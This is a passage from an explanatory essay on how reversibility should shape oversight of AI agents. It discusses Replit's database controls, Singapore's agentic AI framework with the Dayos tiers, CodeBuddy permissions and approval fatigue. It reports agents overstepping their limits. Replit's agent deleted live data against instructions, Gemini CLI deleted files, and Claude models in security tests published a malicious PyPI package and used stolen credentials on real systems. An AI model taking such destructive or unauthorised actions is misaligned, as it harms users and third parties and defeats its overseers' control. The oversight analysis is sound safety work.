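An agent's statement about whether its action can be undone is weak evidence, because a language model can answer confidently without checking. It would be safer for the platform to show users their restore points directly, with expiry dates. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, can open a temporary copy of a database as it stood at a chosen time, so users can check the data before restoring it.

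Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most valuable change, because it can protect live data even when an agent ignores its instructions. Users still need to know how recovery works, because according to Replit's guide, a rollback doesn't restore the database unless the user selects that option, and restoring a live database is a separate procedure.

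Other users may have no such service. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly mentions a case from around the same time in which Gemini CLI, a Google agent, deleted a user's files. Many people keep no version history for files on their own computers.

### A package that ran on 15 outside systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the library's automated defences removed the package, but only after it had run on 15 real systems.

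The package was available for about an hour, according to Fortune (2026). One of the 15 systems was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude obtained and used the company's login credentials. Stolen passwords, unlike stolen fingerprints, can be changed, but changing them would not undo whatever Claude had done with the old ones. None of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them, so without Anthropic's review the repair might have started much later or not at all.

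Fortune also reports that Claude thought it was in a simulation because it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates for its connections. Publishing a harmful package is reversible in a simulation, since the testers can reset everything afterwards, but it was not reversible on the real internet. An agent can therefore misjudge whether an action is reversible because it is wrong about its environment, even if it understands the action itself.

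### How Singapore's framework uses reversibility

Singapore first published its framework for agents in January 2026. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide, so, unlike the EU's AI Act, it does not bind companies. The framework treats reversibility as one factor in how severe a mistake would be, along with the agent's access to sensitive data and the range of things it can do.

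IMDA advises companies to limit what an agent can do before they rely on people to supervise it. An agent should have only the tools and data it needs, and the system should enforce these limits. For example, a company that does not want an agent to delete records should remove the agent's permission to delete them. An instruction not to delete anything is less reliable, since Lemkin's agent deleted data despite his instructions.

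The framework's clearest example is Dayos, a business software company that uses an agent to handle internal IT support requests. Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers.

| Share of requests | Reversibility | Examples | What the agent may do |
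|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Full | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer |
| 30% | Partial | Corrections to links between systems | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Limited | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

A reviewer checks a selection of the first group every two weeks. According to IMDA, errors in this group cause no lasting damage because every action is reversible. This seems too optimistic for access requests. If the agent lets the wrong employee into the payroll folder, an engineer can remove the access in a minute, but the employee may have had two weeks to read everyone's salary. Dayos puts "permission modifications" in its strictest tier, so the risk depends largely on how it distinguishes these from ordinary access requests. Sorting access requests by what the folder contains would be safer.

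IMDA recommends human approval at important points for agents that may take serious actions. These points include irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. They also include high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal.

The default settings of CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, follow a similar pattern. It can read files without approval but needs permission to change them, and this permission lasts for one session. Permission to run a system command can be permanent for a given project or command. Permanent permission is convenient but risky, because a deletion command that was safe when the user approved it may be unsafe once the backup is gone. CodeBuddy can ask again if a command looks suspicious, but it may miss this change because the text of the command is the same.

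### Whether approval prompts become routine

The main objection to approval prompts is that people stop reading them. Chan and colleagues caution that users may ignore warnings that are too frequent or complicated, much as they rarely read terms of service. People also tend to trust automated systems without checking them enough.

Anthropic's study partly fits this worry. Claude Code, its coding agent, asks users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, but by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells the product and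 would benefit from fewer such rules, but its argument is reasonable for most actions.

Interrupting an AI agent works less well for irreversible actions. A user who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. But if the agent sends a confidential file to the wrong client, the user will probably notice only after it has gone. Somebody therefore has to check irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

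The best reply to the objection is to keep approval prompts few by reserving them for irreversible actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day. Approving all of them at 30 seconds each would take over eight hours, and hardly anyone would do it carefully. If 0.8% are irreversible, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each of those eight and finish in 80 minutes.

This reply depends on software that can identify irreversible actions. Suppose it catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the reversible ones. The reviewer would then get about 27 prompts a day, which is still manageable, although fewer than eight would concern irreversible actions. The missed 5% matters more, because an irreversible action would go ahead without review about every two and a half days. The software should therefore prompt the reviewer whenever it cannot determine whether an action is reversible.

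The reply also fails for agents whose ordinary work is irreversible. If every outgoing message needed approval, an agent that answers 300 customers a day would send staff 300 approval requests a day. The company should therefore consider severity as well as reversibility. It could require approval for messages in which the agent refuses a claim or promises money, and hold the rest for half an hour while staff check a sample.

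People plausibly read eight prompts more carefully than a thousand, but Anthropic's figures only show how often users approve actions automatically, not how well they read the prompts they get. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate could mean that the reviewer is careless or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. A company could find out which by planting harmful requests in a test system, as a welfare agency could plant errors to test its monitoring. If a reviewer approves 10 out of 25 planted requests, the company should not count human approval as a reliable safeguard.

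Companies also have to decide what an agent should do when nobody is available to approve an action. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default. This is sensible for deleting a database, since the deletion can nearly always wait, but it would be a bad rule for a hospital agent that pages a doctor when a patient's heart rate drops. Nobody can take back a page once the doctor has woken up, but an unnecessary page only disturbs the doctor's sleep, whereas the patient may not survive the wait for approval.
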